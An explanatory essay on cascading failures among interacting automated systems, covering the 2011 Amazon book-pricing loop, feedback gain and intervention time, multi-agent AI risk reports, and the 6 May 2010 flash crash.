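# Cascading failures among interacting AI systems: flash crashes, human oversight and the absence of intent

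## How separate automated systems can fail together

In a cascading failure, or cascade, each part's fault or reaction sets off further faults or reactions in other parts. The textbook example is a power grid, where a line that trips shifts its load to neighbouring lines, which trip too if they overload. The same pattern can arise among automated systems that different people build and run separately, such as trading programs, online pricing tools or AI agents (AI systems that plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat). Even if each system does just what its owner set it up to do, together they may produce an outcome that none of the owners wanted. Understanding a particular case requires knowing what connected the systems, how much time people had to step in, and whether anybody intended the outcome.

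### The $23 million book about flies

A harmless episode from April 2011 shows most of how separate automated systems can fail together. Two booksellers on Amazon, trading as profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes how a member of his lab went to buy a copy and found used ones from $35.54 and new ones from $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and by the end of that day the more expensive one cost $3,536,675.57.

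Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the rule behind each price. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by roughly 27%. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, which is 1.27 times as much.

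January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), repeating a CNN report, dates Eisen's observations to 8–18 April. On the first day, bordeebook's copy must have cost about $2.2 million (1.27 times profnath's price). Ten rounds of growth bring that to $23.7 million, which fits one round a day. Growing from $134.97 to the peak would take about 51 rounds. If the loop began near that price and kept the same pace, it had already run for some six weeks before Eisen's laboratory came across it. This is a guess, because nobody recorded the early prices.

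Neither rule looks odd by itself. Eisen presumes that profnath had a copy and wanted it to be slightly cheaper than any other. His preferred explanation for bordeebook's rule is that it did not have the book. It would have relied on its better feedback record to attract a buyer, and needed the margin to cover buying a copy elsewhere. Rules of this kind were ordinary. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times account of third-party software that lets Amazon sellers keep a price always below a rival's, for example by $1.

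So nobody intended the $23 million price. The two programs exchanged no messages, and nothing suggests that the sellers had an agreement. The product page connected the programs, because each read the other's price there. The page was a shared environment, which is a market, network, model or service through which separate systems affect one another.

### Feedback gain and the time to react

Feedback gain is the factor by which a disturbance multiplies each time it goes round a loop. The disturbance dies away if the gain is below 1. If the gain is above 1, as it was for the booksellers (1.268), the disturbance grows exponentially for as long as the gain holds.

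The price grew because the two programs formed a loop, and neither would have produced that growth alone. A factor of 0.9983 is a small discount, and a factor of 1.27 is a mark-up that any shop might charge. An auditor who inspected only one program would have found nothing alarming except the lack of a "sanity check" on the final price, which Eisen pointed out.

The gain also determines how long people have. After k rounds, a disturbance of initial size x₀ has grown to x₀ × gᵏ, where g is the gain. Setting this equal to some harmful size H, solving for k, and multiplying by the time per round t gives the time to harm:

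T = t × ln(H/x₀) / ln(g)

If each round multiplies the price by 1.268, as it did with the booksellers, a hundredfold rise takes ln(100)/ln(1.268), or about 19 rounds. That is about 19 days at one round a day, or about 0.19 seconds at one round every 10 milliseconds.

| Gain per round | Rounds to grow a hundredfold | At one round a day | At one round a minute | At one round per 10 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
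| 1.05 | 94 | 94 days | 94 minutes | 0.94 seconds |
| 1.268 | 19 | 19 days | 19 minutes | 0.19 seconds |
| 2 | 7 | 7 days | 7 minutes | 0.07 seconds |

The available time is proportional to the time per round but grows only with the logarithm of the harmful size, so bigger reserves add relatively few rounds. At a gain of 1.268, an owner who can tolerate ten times as much damage gets fewer than ten extra rounds, which is about a week and a half for the booksellers and a tenth of a second for the 10-millisecond loop. Lowering the gain helps most when the new value is close to 1. Going from 1.268 to 1.05 makes the available time almost five times as long.

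If x₀ is the smallest disturbance that anyone could detect, then T is the intervention window: the time between the first detectable sign and serious or irreversible harm. People can stop the growth only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < T

With the book, detection took nearly all the time, and the correction took about a day. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing, while Eisen says only that somebody did. A window of 0.19 seconds gives a person about enough time to press a button when a light comes on, but none to work out what has gone wrong. Only a limit set in advance can act in time. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* remarks that the daily rhythm kept the prices from spiralling totally out of control. This seems right, although nothing in Eisen's account suggests that either seller chose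 the rhythm as a safeguard.

This simplified model assumes one loop, a constant gain, a constant time per round and no ceiling. The book's pricing loop came unusually close to these assumptions because both programs applied a fixed multiplier and no sale interrupted them. In a busy market, the gain changes as the disturbance grows. It rises when frightened traders withdraw and falls when bargain hunters arrive. The formula can therefore distinguish a failure that develops over days from one that takes milliseconds, but it is poor at predicting the hour of a crash.

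### How far a cascade spreads

Gain is suited to describing a single quantity, such as a price, that feeds back on itself. Many cascades are easier to describe by counting failures. For example, a server fails, its traffic moves to two others, one of these fails under the load, and so on. A useful measure of such a cascade is the branching ratio n, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes.

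One initial failure sets off n others on average, those set off n² more, and the expected total, counting the first, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n), for n below 1

A branching ratio of 0.5 gives an expected total of 2 failures. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above, the expected total has no finite value, and only the size of the system or somebody's intervention limits the damage.

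The steepness near 1 makes the total number of failures hard to predict. If engineers estimate a ratio of 0.95 but could be off by 0.04 either way, the expected total could be anywhere from 11 to 100 failures, a range too wide to be much use for planning. A small change, such as a few more customers on each server, can also move a system from the low end of that range to the high end without causing any visible fault at the time.

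An operator who sees a run of isolated incidents could wrongly conclude that the parts of the system hardly affect one another. The expected total is an average over many short cascades and a few long ones. At a ratio of 0.9, each failure directly causes an average of 0.9 others. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, about 41% of initial failures cause no others, even though the average incident grows to ten failures, including the first.

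The branching ratio also doesn't measure how fast a cascade spreads. A cascade with a ratio of 0.9 will stop by itself, but if each step takes milliseconds, it may do all its damage before anyone has read the first alarm.

### Cascade or common cause

When many parts fail at once, they may be failing because they share a faulty component, rather than because one part passes the failure to another as in a cascade. This is called a common-cause failure. For example, an outage at a cloud provider can disrupt a thousand firms that depend on it. The simplest way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to imagine cutting the links between the parts. If profnath's program had been unable to read bordeebook's price, the price spiral would have stopped within a day. In the cloud outage, cutting the links between the firms would help none of them, because they would all still depend on the same provider.

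In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect a small number of similar underlying models to power many AI agents, because only well-resourced developers can afford to build the most advanced ones. Agents that seem unrelated would then share the same weaknesses. The reliance of many actors on the same or similar models, data or suppliers is called monoculture. A similar problem arises when an organisation runs many copies of one agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, that a single flaw then repeats identically in every copy, which does not happen among employees who think independently.

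Owners can guard against a common cause by diversifying their systems, so that one fault no longer reaches everybody, but to contain a cascade they have to slow, weaken or cut the links between systems. More diversity would not have helped the two booksellers, whose rules already differed. The distinction also affects measurement, because an analyst who mistakes a thousand simultaneous failures for a chain will report a branching ratio close to 1 when the true figure may be zero.

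Real events often combine a common cause with a cascade. Hammond and colleagues observe that trading agents with similar strategies may all sell at the same moment because they respond to the same signal. Economists call this herding, and at this stage it resembles a common-cause failure. But the sales lower the price, which leads other agents to sell, and the shared reaction to one signal becomes a cascade.

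Whether a failure counts as a cascade or a common-cause failure can also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, describes an AI system as a stack of eleven layers, from hardware and system software at the bottom, through models and data, to the agents at the top. Failures can spread sideways, from one agent to the agents that depend on it, or vertically between layers. Xing and Lin think vertical spread is more likely to go upward, since upper layers cannot work without the lower ones. If a software fault disables a thousand agents above it, they would call this an upward cascade, while someone who sees only the agents would call it a common-cause failure. Both descriptions are accurate, though the second is more useful to the agents' owners, who can do little about the links among their agents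 but may be able to find a second supplier.

### In what sense "loosely coupled"?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He placed systems on two scales, one for interactions and one for coupling. Interactions are linear when parts affect one another in an expected and visible order, and complex when they do so in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Loosely coupled systems have slack, spare time and substitutes, while tightly coupled systems have processes that cannot wait and steps that must follow a fixed order. The accidents he called normal happen in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, such as nuclear power plants. A university also has complex interactions, but its coupling is loose, so people usually have time to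 discuss a response when something unexpected happens.

This creates a puzzle. People often describe separate automated systems as loosely coupled, and on Perrow's account loose coupling should protect them.

"Loosely coupled" can mean two things here. Applied to the booksellers, it means that the systems have separate owners and no central controller, and affect one another mainly through something they share. For Perrow, coupling was about how strongly and how quickly a change in one part forces a change in another. Two systems can be loosely coupled in the first sense and tightly coupled in the second. Whenever profnath's price changed, bordeebook's program recalculated its own and could not wait to see whether the new price made sense. The only slack was a delay of several hours. If that delay were 10 milliseconds, the owners, contracts and code would be just as separate, but the time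 people had to intervene would shrink from weeks to a fraction of a second.

Automated systems can become linked through the environment they share. One agent's output alters the environment, and another agent takes the altered environment as its input. Reid and colleagues call this substrate coupling, where the substrate is the medium through which agents interact. It happens whether or not any of the agents models the others, and nobody has to approve the connection. A third bookseller who tied a price to the same product page would have joined the loop without telling anyone, and Eisen expected even stranger results with more than two sellers.

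Separate ownership arguably makes matters worse on Perrow's other scale. Neither bookseller could inspect the other's rule, and neither had any reason to test the two rules together. Reid and colleagues list this cross-organisational opacity among their risk factors: each firm's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary, so nobody sees the whole interaction. The result is complex interaction in Perrow's sense. (Eisen did manage to reconstruct both rules from outside, but he had two fixed multipliers to find and ten days in which to find them.)

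Perrow also saw a dilemma over who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for central authority, because a fast process needs a prompt, prescribed response, but complex interaction calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise. He doubted that one organisation could do both. When every system has a different owner, there may be no central authority, and the nearest candidate is whoever runs the shared environment. For example, only Amazon could have capped both sellers' prices. Reid and colleagues reach a similar view about AI agents that damage a shared environment. They assign most of the effective controls, such as automatic pauses, to the shared framework and few to the individual firms.

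### Destabilising dynamics

Both reports use the term "destabilising dynamics" for the wider category that includes the book loop, but they use it in slightly different senses.

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead groups of AI agents to fail. One is that systems which adapt to one another can produce feedback loops and unpredictable behaviour. They treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, which is a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed equations. These quantities include the agents' actions and the state of the environment. If the agents learn, their strategies also change, at a pace that depends on settings such as the learning rate.

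The booksellers' programs did not learn, so a runaway can happen without machine learning. If agents revise their rules as they run, the gain of the loop can change, and a growth time measured last month may no longer hold.

Feedback loops are the first type of instability that Hammond and colleagues describe, and their main example is the flash crash of May 2010, a very fast and deep fall in US share prices. They argue that speed sets flash crashes apart. Competition forces firms to use trading agents that act much faster than their human overseers, so instability might increase wherever fast-moving agents multiply. They also cite mathematical models in which a few fast elements are enough to cause abrupt shifts in an otherwise slow system, but caution that it is unclear how well such models capture real events.

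Other instabilities have no runaway growth in them:

- Cycles. Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns the value of its actions through trial and error, reliably settles on the best policy when one agent uses it alone under modest conditions. When several agents with partly conflicting aims use it together, they may chase one another's strategies and never settle.
- Chaos. Tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. In some theoretical settings this becomes the norm as the number of agents rises. Hammond and colleagues knew of no instance among the most advanced AI systems in early 2025.
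- Phase transitions. A small change, such as the arrival of new agents, tips the whole group into a different pattern of behaviour.
- Distributional shift. Agents meet conditions unlike those of their training because the agents around them have changed.

A group of agents can stay within safe limits for months and then suddenly exceed them. The growth-time formula is of little use in such cases because there is no long exponential climb to watch. The evidence is thin so far, however. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research has used small, abstract games and simple learning programs.

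Reid and colleagues classify destabilising dynamics as a separate type of failure and define it more narrowly. In their definition, many agents decide separately but all make the same move at once, and the combined effect disrupts the market or other environment around them. Their example is a market for insurance or energy with a few sellers and many AI agents that shop for consumers. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a mass of agents switches to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, the agents all leave for whichever seller is now cheapest, and that seller raises its price in turn.

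This definition centers on synchrony, so it fits the Amazon book poorly, since that case involved only two programs, which took turns. The broader definition from Hammond and colleagues fits better. The narrower one is more useful for monitoring a market, because many agents making the same move at the same moment leave a trace that the market's operator can look for, whereas a bad combination of two pricing rules may go unnoticed until the prices become absurd.

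Reid and colleagues do not claim that the switching market exists yet. From conversations with firms in mid-2026, they report that organisations rarely connect AI agents together by design, and that customer-facing agents mostly work within tight limits. They consider the prospect of machine-speed feedback loops outside high-frequency trading to be new. Retail pricing has already moved some way in that direction. They note that major retailers now run autonomous systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. If a loop with the booksellers' gain ran one round an hour with no ceiling on the price, the price would rise a hundredfold in about 19 hours.

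## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by roughly 5% in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. At the low point the main indices were about 9% below the previous day's close, and for a few minutes some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets, investigated the crash and published a joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), almost five months later.

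Investors feared that Greece would default on its debts, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was already down about 2.5%. In the futures market where the crash began, the value of waiting buy orders had also dropped, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

### The futures market and its intermediaries

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The E-mini S&P 500 is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The two sides settle their gains and losses in cash, without delivering any shares. One contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 on the afternoon of the crash. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis, so that a gain on the futures makes up for a loss on the shares.

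E-minis trade only on the computers of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which keep a list of waiting orders, each with a price and a quantity. A seller who wants to trade at once takes the best waiting buy order, then the next best, and so on down the list. The price therefore falls further when the waiting buy orders are few or small. A market's liquidity is the amount traders can sell without moving the price much.

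Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so intermediaries trade with each in turn. A market maker buys from whoever wants to sell now and hopes to resell soon for slightly more. Many high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within thousandths of a second, do the same. Both try to hold very little at any time, because whatever they hold may lose value before they can resell it. Nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep offering to buy.

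### The selling program

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Reuters identified the company as Waddell & Reed, and the regulators were satisfied it was hedging.

The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration. Sellers ordinarily use such a rule because a busy market can usually absorb more selling, so a seller who keeps to a fixed share of volume should not stand out. But the rule uses volume to measure demand, and volume also counts contracts that intermediaries pass to one another.

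The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months. For that sale it combined manual orders with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it completed the whole sale in about 20 minutes.

### How volume fed back into selling

Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute, whatever the program does. If the program sells each contract directly to a buyer who holds it, each sale adds one contract to the market's volume. If each contract instead passes through intermediaries and changes hands ten times within the minute, each sale adds ten.

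| Minute | Program sells, 1 trade per contract | Market volume | Program sells, 10 trades per contract | Market volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20,000 | – | 20,000 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 21,800 | 1,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 21,962 | 3,420 | 54,200 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 21,977 | 4,878 | 68,780 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 21,978 | 6,190 | 81,902 |
| 5 | 1,978 | 21,978 | 7,371 | 93,712 |

In the fifth minute the program sells almost four times as much in the second case as in the first, although no additional lasting buyer has appeared. If V is the market's volume in a given minute and m is the number of trades per contract, then

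V(this minute) = 20,000 + 0.09 × m × V(previous minute)

The feedback gain is 0.09 × m, where m is the number of trades per contract. With one trade per contract, the gain is 0.09 and the loop has little effect. With ten, it is 0.9 and volume climbs towards 200,000 contracts a minute. Above about eleven, the gain exceeds 1 and volume grows until the program has nothing left to sell. The equation does not include price, so a falling price does not slow the selling.

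Nobody has measured m for 6 May, and the real market was more complicated, because other frightened investors' selling also raised volume and the program did not always reach its 9% target. But the intermediaries certainly passed contracts to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 E-minis, about half of all the trading, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect and concluded that the program had responded to the higher volume by selling faster, before lasting buyers had taken the contracts it had already sold.

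### From 2:32 to 2:45:28

At first, high-frequency traders, other intermediaries and longer-term investors absorbed the program's selling. The high-frequency traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally carry.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of those contracts, competing with the program and other sellers. Over the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, more than a third of the market's volume. The E-mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes, then by another 1.7% in the 15 seconds of the hot potato, reaching its low of 1,056.

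Most of that last drop probably took half a second. Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange, told a Senate committee two weeks after the crash that the price fell 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds while several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts. Those contracts were worth about $58 million, a small fraction of the billions of dollars traded in the preceding minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

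At that point an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The selling program kept running until about 2:51. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its pre-drop price.

People therefore had about thirteen minutes between the start of the program and the halt, and about four and a half from the start of the steep fall, though nobody could have reacted within the last half-second. Someone at the mutual fund company who was watching the price could have switched the program off before the halt, but only if they suspected that their own sale was part of the problem, on a day when the whole market was falling anyway.

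### How the fall reached shares

Arbitrage connected the E-mini to the share market. An arbitrageur buys something at a lower price in one market and simultaneously sells its equivalent at a higher price in another. Suppose the E-mini trades at 1,080 while the underlying share prices imply an index of 1,090. A trader who buys one future and sells the matching shares locks in 10 points, or $500, before costs. The purchase pushes the future's price up and the sale pushes the share prices down, so the gap closes.

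On 6 May arbitrageurs bought the cheapened E-minis and sold individual shares or SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 companies and itself trades like a share. This moved some of the selling pressure from the futures market to the share market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the E-mini fell by 3% and SPY fell by about the same amount. The shared environment was a set of public prices, like the booksellers' product page but with thousands of participants. Duffy counted 9,000 user accounts active in the E-mini alone between 2 and 3 p.m.

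In slides for a joint meeting later in May, the SEC and CFTC (2010) compared several measures of the market with their close on 5 May. At its worst the S&P 500 index was down 8.58% and the Dow Jones index 9.16%. The E-mini and SPY stayed close together except at the bottom:

| Time (p.m.) | E-mini, % below 5 May close | SPY, % below 5 May close | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 0.03 |
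| 2:40 | 4.43 | 4.45 | 0.02 |
| 2:45–2:47 | 9.18 | 10.12 | 0.94 |
| 3:00 | 5.12 | 5.05 | 0.07 |
| 4:00 | 3.48 | 3.37 | 0.11 |

### The withdrawal of buyers from individual shares

The regulators' staff described two liquidity crises. The first was in the E-mini and ended with the halt. The second began in individual shares at about 2:45 and worsened while the E-mini was recovering.

Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had set their trading systems to pause when prices moved beyond a fixed limit. The sharp fall in the indices triggered many of these pauses at once. Staff at each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told regulators they had wondered whether their price data were wrong, how much they had already lost, and whether the exchanges might later cancel one half of a paired trade and leave them exposed on the other. Some feared there had been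 a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

Some firms kept quoting prices but widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. Others offered smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market. A few switched back to manual trading and could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm that had installed it, and one firm's absence would hardly have mattered. But the firms had all reacted to the same fall, so their withdrawal looks like the herding described earlier. It also added to the cascade, because prices fell further without those buyers and set off more selling. Many small investors had left their brokers stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell a share if it drops to a given price. These orders now triggered sales in a market with hardly any buyers. Wholesale dealers,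 who usually fill small investors' orders from their own holdings, made matters worse that afternoon by sending most of them to the exchanges.

The absurd prices came from stub quotes. Market makers in some shares had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. A firm that didn't want to trade could meet this requirement with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000, which it never expected anyone to accept. Once every genuine order had gone, the stub quotes were the best prices left, so an exchange's computer that received an order to sell at the best available price carried it out at one cent.

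Trades at extreme prices like these were a small share of all trading. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But in those 20 minutes, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. After the close, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator agreed to cancel all of these trades, but a sale at 59% below the 2:40 price still stood.

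### What the account records show

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed study of who did what. It uses a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the accounts on both sides, to sort more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour.

| Class | Main criterion |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 most active intermediaries |
| Market Makers | All other intermediaries, about 190 on an average day |
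| Fundamental Buyers and Sellers | Ended the day with a net purchase or sale of at least 15% of what they had traded |
| Small Traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts that day |
| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs |

Kirilenko and colleagues classified accounts as intermediaries using only their trading on 3–5 May, the three days before the crash. An account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of those days. Its net position at the end of the day could average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its minute-by-minute holdings could typically stray from that position by no more than 0.5% of volume. An intermediary kept its label on 6 May even if it held far more than usual during the crash, so the classification does not presuppose the result.

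The intermediaries held no more contracts than usual. The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000, long or short, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. Together they could absorb less than a tenth of the 75,000 contracts the program had to sell. In the minutes before the low, Fundamental Sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than Fundamental Buyers bought, and Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference.

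The main finding concerns how the intermediaries reacted to price changes from one second to the next. Kirilenko and colleagues first estimated an equation for the three calm days:

Δyₜ = α + φ·Δyₜ₋₁ + δ·yₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢ·Δpₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ, with i running from 0 to 20

Here yₜ is the group's holding in second t, Δyₜ is the change in that holding, and Δpₜ₋ᵢ is the price change i seconds earlier, measured in the smallest steps the exchange allows. The coefficients βᵢ describe how the group's buying is associated with price changes in the same second and in each of the previous 20. The last term is the part of Δyₜ that the other terms don't account for.

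The same-second coefficient was negative for Market Makers, who bought as the price fell, as textbook market makers do, but positive for High Frequency Traders, who bought as the price rose and sold as it fell. The relationship for High Frequency Traders reversed within about ten seconds. On the calm days, their net buying in one second also tended to come before a price rise in the next, which fits the idea that they reacted to news slightly sooner than anyone else.

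Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these relationships changed while prices collapsed. The Market Makers' relationship did, but the High Frequency Traders' did not.

The fastest traders neither panicked nor left the market. Their share of the day's volume fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded far more contracts than usual. But they normally sold into a falling price, and they kept doing so when buyers were most needed. A 2014 draft of the same paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The abstract of the published version reports only the unchanged pattern, and the text warns against reading the equation causally, because prices and holdings influence each other.

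The data also record only completed trades, not orders that a trader placed and then withdrew. They therefore cannot show whether the list of buy orders shrank to 1% of its morning size because sellers used the orders up or because traders cancelled them. So the finding does not rule out that high-frequency firms withdrew offers to buy. The study is not wholly independent of the regulators' account either, since an early version supplied part of the analysis behind that account and all four authors had worked at the CFTC as employees or contractors.

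### The dispute over the selling program

Everyone agrees that the program ran. The dispute is over how much of the fall it explains.

CME Group (2010) objected to the regulators' staff report the day after it was published. It said that the hedging company made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, and that the company's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. It added that the orders were legitimate and that the mood of the market had been clear well before they arrived. The company, which ran mutual funds, argued in a reply quoted by FOW that its trade could hardly have been driving the price, because the E-mini had rallied during the trade.

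CME Group's 5% figure is less informative than it looks, because total sales include the contracts that intermediaries were passing among themselves, and enough of that trading can make any seller's share look small. The net figures from the regulators' staff suggest a larger role for the program. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors sold more than 80,000 contracts net, 35,000 of them through the program, while other longer-term investors bought about 50,000. Without the program's sales, the two sides nearly balance. But this comparison overstates the program's role, because some of those buyers bought only because the selling had lowered prices.

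A program with a 9% target might achieve less than 5% because its target was based on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is 4.5% of the new. CME Group's figure is therefore compatible with a program that was speeding up as the regulators' staff described, although it may also mean that some of its orders found no buyer.

The company's reply is harder to dismiss. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt at 2:45:28, or about 2,700 a minute, as the price fell. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the five and a half minutes afterwards, at more than 7,000 a minute, while the price rose. Its selling can explain the crash only if buyers were also scarce before the halt and plentiful soon after.

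The program's effect on the price also depends on how it placed its orders. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller never sent an order that would trade immediately. If so, all its orders would have waited for buyers, which puts much less pressure on the price. Kirilenko and colleagues responded by citing a study of the program's trades by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at whatever price is available.

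Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. When arbitrage works, a large seller of E-minis is in effect selling to buyers in both markets, because arbitrageurs pass the selling pressure on to SPY. If arbitrage stops, only buyers in the E-mini are left to absorb the sale, and it moves the price much further.

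The regulators' slides offer some support. At 2:40 the E-mini and SPY were within 0.02 percentage points of each other, yet their lows a few minutes later were almost a full percentage point apart. If arbitrage had been working, it should have kept the two lows close together. But a few freak trades in SPY could have produced the same gap, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The two accounts can both be true if the link first carried the fall into shares and then broke when outside buyers were most needed in the E-mini market. They have different implications for coupling, however. Cutting the link between the two booksellers would have ended the trouble. In May 2010 the link between markets spread the selling to shares, but it also let the share markets absorb some of the pressure on futures. Cutting it early would have protected shares and deepened the fall in futures.

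CME Group later went further than its first objection. In April 2015, after US authorities had charged the trader Navinder Sarao with placing orders that he meant to cancel, CME Group (2015) said it had concluded "along with regulators" that the futures market did not cause the crash. This fits poorly with the joint account, in which the first of the two crises happened in the E-mini. CME Group had an obvious interest in the matter, but the figures in its earlier objection are still valid.

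In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit", and the evidence favours his view. The selling program was probably the largest single contributor. But the same company had sold as many contracts over several hours without a crash, and on 6 May the program sold fastest while prices were rising. The crash took a combination of a fast sale, nervous traders and a shortage of buyers.

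The crash arose from ordinary rules that worked as their owners had set them. One program sold a fixed percentage of trading volume. Intermediaries kept their holdings small, arbitrageurs sold whatever was priced higher, share dealers paused when prices moved too far, and exchanges filled each order at the best listed price. Apart from whatever part Sarao's orders played, the crash did not require anyone to want it, and most of the firms involved had good reason to fear one.

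### How much credit the five-second halt deserves

CME's Stop Logic, the safeguard that stopped trading in the E-mini, guards against chains of stop orders, the futures market's version of investors' stop-loss orders. In such a chain, one order sells into a thin market and lowers the price, which triggers the next order. If the waiting stop orders would carry the price outside a permitted range, the exchange's computer suspends trading. For the E-mini in 2010, the range was 6 points in either direction and the suspension lasted five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute. The exchange then reopened the market with the same kind of auction it used each morning, which matches the accumulated orders at a single price.

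The timing is consistent with the view that the halt ended the fall. The price reached its low immediately before the halt, and the regulators' slides state that the rebound began with it. The halt could plausibly have done so because selling pressure eased during the five seconds while buy orders accumulated. The auction then let all those buyers trade together, so sellers no longer had to work their way down an almost empty list of buy orders. The end of the large sale cannot explain the recovery, because the program still had more than half of it left to sell.

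However, this single halt can't show that the pause caused the recovery, because nobody can observe how the same market would have moved after 2:45:28 without it. Such a safeguard acts only after an extreme move, and extreme moves often reverse by themselves. The price had fallen the last 12.75 points in half a second on only 1,100 contracts, and a price that falls so far on so little selling may rebound as soon as anyone notices that it is cheap. A trader's computer would have detected the low price within milliseconds, with or without the halt.

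The halt also did not directly help individual shares, many of which kept falling for several minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. Their buyers returned only after firms had checked their data and systems. The pause probably helped stop the fall in futures at that moment. The evidence is not enough to tell how much further the E-mini would otherwise have dropped, or whether it would have recovered more slowly. Estimating that would require data from many halts and from similar falls that just missed the trigger.

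## What people could do in time: sub-second price jumps and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010 the mutual fund company's staff had time to switch off the selling program, but little reason to suspect it. Time is only part of what people need in order to stop an automated system. They face four limits:

- Detection: somebody has to notice that something is wrong.
- Diagnosis: somebody has to find out which system is responsible, and why.
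- Authority to stop: a person who is present must have the right to shut that system down.
- Knowledge of what a stop will do: that person needs a fair idea of the consequences, because stopping a system can also cause damage.

Many price jumps in individual shares end before anyone can notice them, so the other three limits never apply. At Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, the trouble on 1 August 2012 lasted 45 minutes. Senior staff saw unwanted positions building up when the market opened but could not quickly find the cause, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

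### Price jumps too fast for human reactions

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched a millisecond-by-millisecond record of share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme events. They counted a crash when the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike met the same criteria in the opposite direction. They found 18,520 events, more than ten per trading day. A revised version appeared in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

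A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least about one second to notice a signal and physically respond. Most of the price jumps were shorter than that. Jumps lasting 100–200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900–1,000 milliseconds.

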